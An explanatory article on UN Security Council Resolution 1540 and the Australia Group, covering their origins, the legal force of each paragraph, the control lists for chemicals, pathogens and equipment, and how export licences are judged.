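# UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group: controlling chemical and biological technology and know-how

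## What are Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group?

UN Security Council *Resolution 1540*, adopted on 28 April 2004, requires every UN member state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, meaning people and organisations that act without the lawful authority of any state. Governments must not support such actors, must outlaw their attempts to get or use the weapons, and must control the materials, equipment and technology used to make them.

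The Australia Group is older, smaller and much less formal. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, agree on common lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins, equipment, software and know-how. Each member then requires its exporters to get a licence before sending a listed item abroad. The Group deals only with chemical and biological weapons; separate groups of supplier states cover nuclear goods and missiles. It is named after Australia, which called the first meeting in 1985.

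### Dual-use items and export licences

Most of what a weapons programme needs to buy is not itself a weapon. Dual-use items are goods, software or knowledge with both peaceful and weapons uses. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the lawyer Christer Ahlström counts items as dual-use if they were not specially designed or adapted for military use but a military programme could use them. For example, chemical plants use corrosion-resistant reactor vessels for ordinary production, and the Australia Group lists them because a plant making chemical weapons could use them too.

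Banning trade in goods like these would hurt many legitimate businesses, so governments require an export licence, which is official permission for a particular export. The exporter tells the authorities what the item is, who will receive it and what the buyer wants it for. Officials decide whether this account is credible and whether the goods might end up elsewhere. The Australia Group's *Background Paper* says that governments refuse an export only when they have a particular concern that the buyer will divert the goods to weapons.

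Even when officials grant a licence, the process is useful because it gives the government a record of who is buying what. The Group also presents licensing as a service to companies, since it lowers their risk of accidentally supplying a weapons programme and facing penalties. *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), a booklet that Romania's National Agency for Export Controls prepared with the Group's chair, describes the effect on total trade as minimal but gives no figures.

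Licensing, however, binds only exporters in countries that require a licence. A buyer refused by one government can try a supplier in another country, and if the rules there are looser, the refusal does little more than delay the purchase. The Australia Group addresses this problem among a limited set of suppliers, and Resolution 1540 addresses it across all UN member states.

### What the two conventions ban

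Export controls support two treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Before these treaties, the main rule was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited using such weapons but left states free to make and store them.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the 189 states that have joined agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and to destroy any they hold or divert them to peaceful purposes. They may not transfer the weapons to anyone or help anyone acquire them. Each must also take the national measures needed to prevent these activities on its own territory.

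The treaty has only 15 articles and no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask the Security Council to investigate. Governments have tried for decades to add a way of verifying compliance, without success. At their annual meeting in June, members of the Australia Group (2026) were still encouraging progress on verification in a working group.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is far more elaborate. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It has 193 parties, according to a background document reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the treaty prohibits the development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Parties must destroy their stockpiles and the factories that produced them.

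The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they do. It also monitors certain toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, so that industry uses them only for permitted purposes. A party that doubts another's compliance can demand a surprise "challenge inspection", which the other has no right to refuse. The convention also requires each state to enforce the ban against people and companies within its jurisdiction.

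Both treaties allow peaceful uses of chemistry and biology. The biological convention gives its parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and the chemical convention has a similar article on economic and technological development. Export controls have therefore always drawn the complaint that they take away rights the treaties grant.

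### Iraq and the founding of the Australia Group

In early 1984 a UN investigation team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. This use violated the Geneva Protocol. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* cites a declassified 1991 CIA report that put Iranian casualties from these weapons at more than 50,000.

The finding embarrassed the industrial countries because Iraq had bought at least some of its precursor chemicals and other materials through legitimate trade channels, as the Australia Group's *History* recounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention would not open for signature for another nine years, so there was no general treaty ban on producing chemical weapons and no common system for monitoring sales of their ingredients.

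Several governments reacted in April 1984 by requiring licences for exports of certain chemicals. They acted separately, and their rules differed in which chemicals they covered and how officials applied them. Buyers soon began to exploit the differences. In April 1985 Australia proposed that the countries with such controls meet to make them consistent, and that June 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels.

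The countries that met in Brussels agreed only that it was worth exploring how to make their existing controls more effective, and they kept meeting. Neither that meeting nor any since has produced a treaty. The Australia Group's *Introduction* states that participants take on no legally binding obligations, and that the arrangement depends on their shared commitment and on the strength of each country's own measures. In *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*, Australia's foreign minister, Wong (2025), noted that the country still serves as permanent chair and secretariat.

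Because the Australia Group was informal, its members could change their lists by agreement among themselves, without amending a treaty or waiting for parliaments. In 1990, as evidence grew that biological weapons programmes were also using dual-use materials, they extended the work to biological items. Membership has grown from the original 15 countries to 42, and the newest member is India, which joined in 2018 (Australia Group, 2025).

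The Group's purpose also widened. Its founders wanted to stop their own companies from supplying Iraq's government. By 2005 its guidelines aimed to limit the risk from chemical and biological activities "by states or non-state actors", and referred to terrorism as well as proliferation (the spread of these weapons).

### From September 2001 to Resolution 1540

In 1995, years before Resolution 1540 was written, the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo carried out a terrorist attack with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Yet according to Ahlström, the spread of such weapons to non-state actors was not on the international agenda until the attacks on the United States of 11 September 2001. Those attacks involved no chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but they changed estimates of how much harm a non-state group would be willing to do and how well it could organise.

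The Security Council responded within weeks with Resolution 1373, which ordered all states to take wide-ranging measures against terrorism and noted its links to the illegal movement of deadly materials. Two years later, on 23 September, US President Bush used his *Address to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2003) to ask the Council for a new "antiproliferation resolution". He wanted it to call on all UN members to make proliferation a crime, enact strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within their borders. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted seven months later, includes all three requests in more careful legal language.

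While diplomats were drafting the resolution, the Abdul Qadeer Khan affair gave them a vivid example. On 4 February 2004 Khan, the scientist who had led Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, admitted on television that for two decades he had secretly helped North Korea, Libya and Iran towards nuclear weapons, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards, as Yourish and D'Souza reported in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

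A week after the confession, *Remarks at the National Defense University* (Bush, 2004) described how the network operated. Khan and his associates sold blueprints and expertise as well as hardware. They had parts made in Malaysia and ran the shipping and the money through a computer company in Dubai. German and Italian authorities had stopped a ship bound for Libya and found parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges in containers declared as used machine parts. Bush also urged the Council to pass the resolution quickly.

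The United States requested the resolution more than four months before Khan confessed, so his confession did not prompt it. American and British intelligence had been following his network for years, though, and the people who wrote the speech may well have had it in mind. The affair widened the problem that governments thought they were solving. After September 2001 they worried about terrorists as buyers, but Khan was a seller whose known customers were states, and part of what he sold was knowledge.

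He was also on the Pakistani government's payroll throughout. The resolution's definition of a non-state actor can include even a government employee who trades without lawful authority from any state, whether for money or for a cause. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing for the London institute Chatham House, point out that it also covers an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without government authorisation.

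The United States and Britain first negotiated the resolution between themselves, then with China, France and Russia, the other permanent members of the Council, before the ten elected members saw a text. More than 30 countries from outside the Council commented at an open meeting on 22 April 2004. Many shared the resolution's aim but had reservations about the Council making general law for all other countries. The draft changed little, and the Council adopted it unanimously six days later.

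The Security Council acted even though treaties on these weapons already existed, partly because their drafters had worried mainly about states arming themselves or one another. Still, the biological convention forbids transfers to any recipient, which on its face includes a terrorist group, and the chemical convention explicitly requires states to bind private persons, so Ahlström treats it as a possible exception to this focus on states. But the treaties specified less about what a government must do at home, such as how closely it should guard dual-use materials or what it should check at its borders. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst add that the treaties did not sufficiently cover missiles and other means of delivery.

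Treaties also bind only the states that join them. In 2004 the United Nations had 191 members, while the biological convention had 151 parties and the chemical convention 164. A trafficker needed only one country without the relevant laws. Amending the treaties would have taken years and might have failed. The export control groups could update their rules quickly, but they had even fewer members.

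Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council act against threats to international peace, and its decisions under that chapter bind all UN members, whichever treaties they have signed. By declaring the proliferation of these weapons such a threat, the Council could impose the same duties on every government at once.

The resolution does not name the Australia Group, but it welcomes the non-proliferation work of "multilateral arrangements", a phrase that covers groups of this kind. It also defines "related materials" partly by reference to the items such arrangements cover. This link helps governments that have to build export controls from nothing, because they can adopt a ready-made list. Many countries outside the Group use its lists.

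Neither arrangement has inspectors like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The resolution set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all 15 Council members, to monitor how states implement it, largely through their own reports. The Council first gave the committee a two-year mandate and has since extended it to 30 November 2032, as Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663* records. A Group of Experts supports the committee. According to Security Council Report (2026), only six of the group's nine posts were filled in March 2026, and a comprehensive review of the resolution's implementation is due by December 2027.

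The Australia Group scrutinises countries most closely when they apply to join. Its *Membership* page explains that existing members examine a candidate's export control system and must all agree before the candidate can join. After joining, each government decides on its own export licences and enforces its own rules.

| | Resolution 1540 | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter | No binding obligations; members act through national law |
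| **Membership** | Every UN member state, automatically | 42 countries and the European Union, admitted by consensus |
| **Target** | Mainly non-state actors, but the duty to control materials applies to transfers to states as well | States and non-state actors |
| **Scope of controls** | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery, and related materials | Listed chemicals, pathogens, toxins, equipment, technology and software relevant to chemical and biological weapons |
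| **Who checks** | The 1540 Committee and its Group of Experts, without inspectors | Members vet applicants; after that, each government polices its own exporters |

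## What does Resolution 1540 require of every state?

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is four pages long, and its main legal demands take up about one page. A preamble gives the Council's reasons, and twelve numbered "operative" paragraphs then state what the Council decides, requests or urges. The first three of these set out what a government may not do itself, what it must forbid others to do and which goods it must control.

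### Paragraphs 1 and 2: no support, and laws against the weapons

Under paragraph 1, states must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. This duty applies without any national legislation. "Any form" is broad enough to include money, shelter and technical advice as well as equipment. But the recipient must be attempting one of the listed activities, so a government that gives rifles to a militia that isn't doing so does not breach paragraph 1, though it may breach other rules.

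A footnote in the resolution limits "means of delivery" to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver the weapons, which leaves out piloted aircraft. Earlier drafts covered systems merely intended for such use. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expected the final wording to protect legitimate trade in missiles and drones.

Paragraph 2 requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from engaging in the same seven activities. The laws must also cover anyone who attempts, assists or finances them, or takes part as an accomplice. A group that never produces a usable weapon has still broken such a law, and so has a donor who knowingly paid for its equipment. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" emphasizes terrorism but does not limit the ban to it, so the ban also covers a trader who wants only profit.

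Diplomats usually call the obligation in paragraph 2 a duty to criminalise, although the paragraph does not use the word "criminal". At the UN Security Council's open debate on 22 April 2004, France said that each state would be free to define the penalties. That freedom is limited, because a ban on possessing nerve agent that carried only a small fine would hardly be effective. It is difficult to see how a state could meet the duty without criminal law.

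Many states already had some of these laws because the Chemical Weapons Convention required them. Britain already had four acts of Parliament, dating from 1974 to 2002, on biological weapons, chemical weapons, terrorism and exports. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expected the resolution to require the most work from states outside the treaties and from members that had not carried them out.

### Paragraph 3: control over materials

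Paragraph 3 requires every state to set up domestic controls to prevent proliferation, because a ban on weapons does little good if anyone can buy the means of making them. These must include "appropriate controls over related materials", meaning certain materials, equipment and technology that could be used in a weapons programme. Only this paragraph sets requirements for related materials, so a state must keep track of a dual-use chemical but does not have to outlaw its possession.

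Subparagraph (a) requires states to account for these items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport. Accounting means keeping records good enough to detect a loss, such as how much of a toxic chemical a plant received, how much it used and how much should be left. Subparagraph (b) adds physical protection, such as locks, guards and limits on who may enter a store.

Subparagraph (c) requires states to have border controls and policing that can detect, deter, prevent and combat illicit trafficking and brokering. A broker arranges a sale between other parties and may never touch the goods, so a customs service that checks only cargo will miss the broker. States must act consistently with international law, and the resolution gives them no new right to stop foreign ships on the high seas.

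Subparagraph (d) contains the longest list of duties. It requires states to control exports, transit (goods crossing a country on their way elsewhere), trans-shipment (goods changing vessel or vehicle during the journey) and re-export (goods that come in and leave again). States must also control financing, transport and other services for this trade where these would contribute to proliferation. They must have end-user controls, which are checks on who will finally receive an item and why, and criminal or civil penalties for breaking the rules.

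Delegations disagreed about whether the resolution concerned only non-state actors. Pakistan argued at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), where the Council voted, that the preamble limited the resolution to the threat from non-state actors. Spain thought that the term "non-proliferation" covered states as well. The wording supports Spain's view, since paragraph 3, unlike paragraphs 1 and 2, never mentions non-state actors. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst also read it as requiring controls whether states, companies or terrorist groups hold the items. A licensing office that approved every sale to a foreign government would therefore be misreading its duties.

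### Which paragraphs bind, and which only urge

The opening verb of each paragraph in Resolution 1540 shows its legal force. Paragraphs 1 to 5 begin with "Decides", and UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions. Pakistan had asked the sponsors to group these five paragraphs together, and its ambassador, Munir Akram, said at the vote that only they created binding obligations.

Not every clause in these five paragraphs is a command. Paragraph 4 creates the 1540 Committee, but it only "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months. The World Trade Organization secretariat's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* describes that report as a requirement. At the vote, the American delegate said the resolution "asked" states for a report, which is closer to the text.

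Paragraph 5 bars any interpretation of the resolution's obligations that would conflict with or alter the rights and duties of parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the chemical and biological conventions. It also preserves the responsibilities of the OPCW and of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The clause was needed because, under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Council decisions of this kind override other international obligations. Without it, a government could have argued that its new duty to control exports outranked the biological convention's right to peaceful exchange. Paragraph 5 does not settle how far that right extends, and states still disagree about it.

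From paragraph 6 onwards, the Council mostly urges states to act rather than requiring them to. It recognises that national control lists are useful and calls on states to develop them "when necessary". It invites states that are able to do so to help those lacking the laws, experience or money to comply. It also calls on states to support the non-proliferation treaties and to explain the rules to industry and the public.

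Paragraph 10 calls on states to cooperate against trafficking. Early drafts went further and would have authorised states to use force to stop ships carrying suspect cargo, within the limits of national and international law. The sponsors dropped that provision at the request of China and others.

Although the resolution is binding, it does not itself authorize punishing states that fail to comply. Britain said in the open debate that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision, and Germany repeated the point after the vote. In paragraph 11, the Council leaves room for such decisions by saying that it will monitor implementation closely and may take further steps.

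### How much room "appropriate effective" leaves

The Council attached the words "appropriate" and "effective" to almost every duty and defined neither. The sponsors presented this as leaving states free to decide how to comply. The United States expected each country to act in the way "that best suits" its legal system. Spain called the resolution "not intrusive", because states could write its obligations into domestic law as they wished. Britain added that countries with strong laws might need no new measures.

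Resolution 1540 lets each state choose how to meet its obligations. A state may pass one comprehensive statute or amend five old ones, and it may put licensing in the trade ministry or in customs, but it may not go without export controls because its exports are small. Paragraphs 2 and 3 also require enforcement, so a law that no prosecutor or customs officer ever applies should not count as compliance.

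The 1540 Committee, however, cannot overrule a government's judgment about which measures are appropriate. It keeps a table for each country, called a matrix, of the measures that the country has on record, but the WTO's account stresses that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. If a government insists that an old customs code is appropriate to its trade, the committee can only encourage it to look for gaps. The Security Council could overrule the government, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the decision.

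The word "appropriate" should let small countries do less where they have less to control. Murray McCully, New Zealand's foreign minister, doubted that it had done so. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016)* (2016), he told the Council that it was neither sensible nor realistic to put the same administrative and reporting burdens on Tuvalu or Nauru as on France, and that much of the legislation had little direct relevance to such islands.

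### Related materials and the Australia Group's lists

How much a state must control under paragraph 3 depends on the definition of "related materials". The footnote limits them to materials, equipment and technology that could be used for the weapons or their means of delivery and that are also covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or included on "national control lists".

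The second test leaves a large gap for knowledge. The footnote names technology without defining it, and know-how that no treaty, arrangement or list covers is not related material. If a researcher develops a new, unlisted production method, paragraph 3 does not clearly oblige her government to control it before she publishes or sells it. One could argue that it does, because the paragraph requires effective controls to prevent proliferation, "including" controls over related materials, and "including" suggests that there may be others. But this argument is weak because it depends on one word, and the Council did not say what the other controls would be.

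Paragraphs 1 and 2 do not depend on lists. If the researcher knowingly teaches her method to a group that is trying to make a weapon, she is assisting the attempt, and paragraph 2 requires her country's law to forbid that. If a government lends the group its experts, it violates paragraph 1. So the resolution covers unlisted know-how once someone uses it to help a weapons effort, but it does not require anyone to check beforehand.

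It is harder to say whether the definition makes the Australia Group's lists binding on countries outside the Group. The wording allows the argument, because the Group is an arrangement, its lists are plainly relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and the footnote is not limited to arrangements that a state has joined. The drafters did add such a limit elsewhere. Akram thanked them for specifying, in two preamble passages and in paragraph 8(a), that references to treaties concerned the parties to them. He mentioned no such change to the footnote, which still refers to treaties and arrangements in general.

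There is more evidence that the resolution does not make the Australia Group's lists compulsory. During the open debate, Akram warned that lists prepared by "closed regimes", such as the Australia Group, could not be imposed on outsiders. France, which was about to become a sponsor, assured the same meeting that the draft did not compel any state to follow the rules of instruments it had chosen not to join. Paragraph 6 supports this reading, because the Council would have had little reason to urge states to develop their own lists if the Group's were already compulsory. It would also be strange if the lists legally bound outsiders when the Group's own members accept no legal obligation to follow them. According to the WTO's account, too, neither the resolution nor the committee requires any particular list.

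It also makes more sense to read "national control lists" narrowly, as each state's own list. If the phrase meant any country's list, one government could expand every other state's duties by adding an item to its own.

Still, a state can hardly manage without a list, because customs officers need names and specifications and cannot look for "related materials" in general. The Chemical Weapons Convention supplies some of these in its schedules of chemicals. The Biological Weapons Convention has no list of agents, and the only equipment it bans is designed to use them for hostile purposes, which leaves out most of the ordinary laboratory and production equipment that a weapons programme might buy. A government that wants working biological controls has to get these details elsewhere, and the Australia Group has published lists that provide them. Non-members do not have to adopt these lists,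 but their duty to have effective controls gives them a strong reason to adopt something similar.

### A small state with a free port

Resolution 1540 matters even to states that make no weapons-related goods, because trafficking can pass through them, as the Khan network's use of Dubai showed. An island state with no chemical or biological industry and only one hospital laboratory could still be a transit point if it had a busy free port, a zone where traders can store, repack and forward goods without paying customs duty.

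For example, a foreign manufacturer might send corrosion-resistant reactor vessels to a trading company in the zone, which stores them for two weeks and then sells them to a buyer in a third country. A local bank handles the payment, and a local agent books the onward voyage. If the island's old customs law treats the zone as outside its customs territory, the vessels have never officially entered or left the country. Paragraph 3 still requires the government to have controls that apply to the storage, re-export, payment and freight.

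| Duty | Law the island needs | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibit weapons activity** (paragraph 2) | Offences for all three kinds of weapon and their means of delivery, including attempts, complicity, assistance and finance | Police and prosecutors |
| **Account for and protect items** (3(a) and (b)) | Record-keeping and security rules for warehouses, carriers and the hospital laboratory | Port authority and health ministry |
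| **Control the border** (3(c)) | Powers to inspect and hold cargo inside the free zone, and to investigate brokers | Customs, coast guard and police |
| **Control trade** (3(d)) | An act on exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, with licences, end-user checks, penalties and a control list | A small licensing office, working with customs |
| **Control finance and services** (3(d)) | Rules for banks and freight agents on refusing and reporting suspect business | Central bank or financial intelligence unit |

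The most urgent reform is to give customs officers authority inside the zone, because the other trade rules depend on it. The licensing office might be two or three people in the trade ministry. Officers could not open every container, and "effective" controls cannot sensibly require that. But they could search cargo declarations for listed goods, ask who the final user is and hold a shipment when the answer makes no sense.

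Shipping companies can do some of the screening. James Min, a trade lawyer at the logistics company DHL, told the Council in 2016 that his firm checked customers worldwide against UN and national lists of restricted people and organisations. But he did not want companies to do the police's job, and he complained that export control laws differ between countries. This is a good reason for the island to copy an established control list, which carriers and exporters will already know, instead of inventing one.

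It also needs no inspectors for chemical plants it does not have, and its rules for laboratories can be short. If even this reduced programme is too expensive, it can ask other states for help under paragraph 7, though they have no duty to provide it.

### What the later resolutions added

The Council has adopted several later resolutions on the subject without changing paragraphs 1 to 3 or the definitions. Resolution 1673 (2006) extended the committee's mandate by two years and called on states to report if they had not yet done so. Resolution 1810 (2008) extended it by another three years and encouraged governments to prepare voluntary action plans. Resolution 1977 (2011) gave the committee a ten-year mandate with periodic comprehensive reviews. Resolution 2325 (2016) endorsed the findings of one such review and called on all states to strengthen their controls, and Resolution 2663 (2022)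 set the current term. Providing the extra information these resolutions request from governments, such as the texts of their laws, remains voluntary, as the WTO's account explains.

Two of the later resolutions deal more directly with knowledge. Resolution 1977 stresses the need for states to control access to "intangible transfers of technology", in which know-how or software moves without an object crossing a border, for example by email or through teaching. This passage is in the preamble, so it can help in interpreting the resolution but creates no duty. In an operative paragraph, Resolution 2325 calls on states to take account of "rapid advances in science and technology" when they carry out Resolution 1540. Legally, this is only an appeal to states, which is how Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, described it to the Council. The preamble of Resolution 2663 also expresses concern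 that non-state actors might exploit such advances.

Some members had wanted the 2016 text to go further. McCully complained that the Council could not even agree to let the committee offer unsolicited help to states that might need it, because some members saw this as intruding on sovereignty. China's representative warned against measures that overstepped their bounds.

As a result, a government that controls only listed technology may be ignoring the Council's advice, but it would be hard to show that it has broken paragraph 3. That paragraph clearly covers new kinds of know-how when a treaty, an arrangement or a national list includes them. Many governments take their national lists from elsewhere, so groups like the Australia Group do much of the work of keeping the controls up to date.

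## What does the Australia Group control, and how?

The Australia Group keeps five common control lists, which cover precursor chemicals, equipment for chemical plants, pathogens and toxins that harm people and animals, pathogens that harm plants, and biological equipment. The lists also cover some software, as well as related technology, which roughly means the specific know-how needed to develop, produce or use a listed item.

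### Chemicals and chemical plants

The Australia Group's *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) covers 91 chemicals. Only 40 carry a reference to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so more than half are chemicals that the treaty does not single out. Some of these are ordinary industrial products, such as sodium fluoride, an ingredient of many toothpastes. Members have a common approach to mixtures, since licensing every product that contains a trace of a listed chemical would make little sense.

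Controlled equipment is harder to define than a controlled chemical, which can be identified by its formula. Nearly every chemical factory has tanks, valves and pumps, so the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) defines most items by what they are made of and, in many cases, by their size. A reaction vessel needs a licence if it holds more than 100 litres but less than 20,000, and every surface that touches the chemicals is made of glass, titanium, a high-nickel alloy or another listed material. Heat exchangers, distillation columns, valves and pumps have their own limits. The list also includes remotely operated filling equipment, incinerators designed to destroy chemical weapons, and certain toxic gas monitors.

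Such technical definitions can fail to capture the purpose of a sale, so the list also has two general rules. The controls cover any complete plant designed to make a chemical weapon agent or a listed precursor, whatever its size. They exempt equipment specially designed for a civil use, such as food processing or water purification, if its design makes it unsuitable for handling the chemicals of concern.

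### Pathogens, toxins and biological equipment

The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has entries for 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins and two fungi. They include the causes of smallpox, Ebola, anthrax and plague. The group's separate *List of Plant Pathogens for Export Control* (2022) has 18 core entries, including pathogens of wheat, rice, potatoes and coffee.

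Neither list sets a minimum quantity, and a minimum would mean little for organisms that multiply. For human and animal diseases, the controls apply to isolated live cultures, including dried or dormant ones, and to deliberately contaminated material. Authorised vaccines are exempt, and so are packaged medicines that contain botulinum neurotoxin. A laboratory also needs a licence to send genes specific to a listed virus, or genes from a listed bacterium or fungus if those genes are a significant hazard in themselves or could make another organism more dangerous. This applies whether the laboratory took the genes from nature or synthesised them.

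Biological equipment has numerical thresholds, and the best known is for fermenters, the vessels in which companies and laboratories grow microbes or cells. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters with an internal volume of 20 litres or more that can grow them without releasing aerosols. A 19-litre model does not need a licence, although there is no important biological difference between it and a 20-litre model, which does. The limit is a compromise, because a lower one would cover more of the small machines that research laboratories order and a higher one would exempt more production equipment.

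The Group also says governments should alert industry to fermenters below the limit, and asks for special attention to combined orders. A supplier who receives a strange order for small fermenters then has a reason to call the authorities, even though the list doesn't require a licence for them.

The Australia Group also changes thresholds as machines improve. The 2022 edition of the same list covered automated nucleic acid synthesizers, which make DNA or RNA, if they were designed to produce continuous strands of more than 1,500 bases (genetic letters) with an error rate below 5%. By October 2025 the Group had cut the length to 500 bases and removed the error-rate requirement, so the entry now covers many more machines.

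The Group sometimes rewrites an entry because a product has changed. The 2022 entry for centrifugal separators covered machines that had steel or titanium components and could be sterilised with steam. Manufacturers then began selling single-use separators with disposable parts. The US export licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, considered their potential for misuse comparable to that of the listed machines (*Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions*, 2024). The Group expanded the entry in 2024 to include them.

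### How officials judge an export

Suppose a company in a member country wants to sell a 50-litre fermenter to a vaccine maker outside the Group, with a local distributor handling delivery. The fermenter exceeds the 20-litre limit, so the company applies for a licence. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set out what officials should consider.

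Officials should first check whether the vaccine maker, the distributor or anyone else in the deal has taken part in secret or illegal purchasing. They should also check whether a government has refused to supply this buyer before and whether the buyer has diverted earlier purchases. Officials also ask whether a 50-litre fermenter suits the vaccine work the buyer describes and, as far as they can tell, whether the buyer can store and handle it securely. Where appropriate, the distributor should be able to provide an authenticated certificate that names both the importer and the final user.

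Officials also consider the capabilities and aims of the chemical and biological activities in the buyer's country, the quality of its export controls, the treaties that apply and the risk that terrorists will get hold of the item. The Guidelines don't weight these factors and allow officials to add others, so two careful governments could reach different decisions about whether to export the same fermenter.

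The government should refuse the licence if it judges, on "all available, persuasive information", that the fermenter is meant for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or that the risk of diversion is significant. Because diversion is a ground for refusal, officials can turn down an honest buyer whose security is poor or whose distributor they do not trust. But vague distrust of the buyer's country does not seem to be enough, since the information must be "persuasive".

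Before approving the sale, officials should also consider whether the fermenter might end up in a third country. They can be satisfied that the buyer does not intend to re-export it, or that the buyer's government would control a re-export under the same Guidelines. Otherwise, they should obtain satisfactory assurances that nobody will pass the machine on without their consent. Such assurances are more useful if someone can check them once the machine is abroad.

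The Guidelines let a government use faster procedures for exports to countries whose non-proliferation record it considers consistently excellent. A rule in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, went further by generally requiring no US licence to export one kind of biological software to other members of the Group.

### Catch-all controls and refusals by other members

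If the fermenter held only 15 litres, it would not need a licence under the list, but it might under a catch-all control. Members' regulations should require a licence for an unlisted item when the authorities tell the exporter that the item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons activities. An exporter who is aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

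The government can therefore act on a mere possibility, but the exporter's duty begins only with awareness. A sales manager who is uneasy about an order does not have to report it under the Guidelines, although national law may require more. The catch-all is a sensible supplement to the lists because it can cover a product that no expert thought to include, but it works only when an official or exporter has some information about the buyer's intentions.

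Now suppose the fermenter again holds 50 litres, but another member refused last year to license a similar one for the same vaccine maker. Under the no-undercut policy, the government considering the new export may approve an "essentially identical" one only after consulting the government that refused. Equipment counts as essentially identical if it has the same or similar specifications and performance and is sold to the same recipient. Chemicals and pathogens count if they are the same substance or organism.

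The second government only has to consult the first. If it still thinks the vaccine maker is genuine after hearing the first government's reasons, it can approve the sale. The policy does not apply once the earlier refusal has expired or the first government has withdrawn it. It also excludes refusals under catch-all controls, so a member that had stopped the 15-litre fermenter could not count on being consulted. The Guidelines only encourage members to share information about such cases. Still, the policy makes it much less likely that one member will undercut another by accident, which was a serious problem when the Group began.

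None of this is legally binding between the members. The Guidelines are written as a declaration that each government makes for itself, with a blank for its name, and they leave the decision on a transfer to that government's "sole and sovereign judgment". They contain no penalty for a member that ignores them. National law, however, turns the Guidelines into rules that the company must obey, and its government can prosecute it for shipping the fermenter without a licence. Other members can complain if the government grants a licence unwisely, but they cannot cancel it.

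### How an item gets onto a list

The Australia Group publishes four "factors for consideration" for adding, changing or removing an item:

- whether anyone has used the item, or tried to get it, for chemical or biological weapons
- whether it has significant potential for such use
- whether controlling it would hinder the spread or use of the weapons
- whether governments could carry out and enforce the control at a reasonable cost

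These factors guide the discussion, and a proposal does not have to satisfy all of them. They can also conflict. For example, weapons programmes have acquired the bacterium that causes tetanus, but it is found almost everywhere, so a licence requirement would probably achieve little. The Group puts it on a separate warning list. The Group can also remove items from its lists, as it did in March 2026 with an entry that had been lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus in the 2023 edition.

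*The Australia Group at 40* (2025), a paper by Kolja Brockmann, a researcher associated with SIPRI, for a European network of think tanks, describes how the Group decides on changes to its control lists. Technical experts discuss new developments in one standing body. Licensing and policy officials then consider proposals in another, the Implementation Meeting, which makes most decisions on list changes. The Implementation Meeting works by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. Its decisions usually need no further approval from the annual plenary, the meeting of all members.

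The Group normally meets for the plenary and for one smaller meeting between plenaries. It can also finish some business in writing through a "silence procedure", in which members provisionally accept a change and it becomes final if nobody objects by a set date. Even after a change is final, exporters have no new duty until their own government changes its law. The UK Government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) uses the letter A to mark entries that come from the Australia Group.

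#### Two recent additions

The first case concerns software for nucleic acid synthesizers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The synthesizers were already on the list. The United States worried that the software could help someone make pathogens or toxins without obtaining controlled samples, and it proposed a national control on 6 November 2020. One respondent objected that the phrase "capable of" would cover software designed for other purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a narrower rule would leave too much uncontrolled.

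Members provisionally agreed to the control at a virtual meeting in May 2021 and adopted it through the silence procedure. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *New Export Controls on Software Capable of Contributing to Biological Weapons Proliferation*, dates the final decision to August. The American rule took effect on 5 October, eleven months after the proposal.

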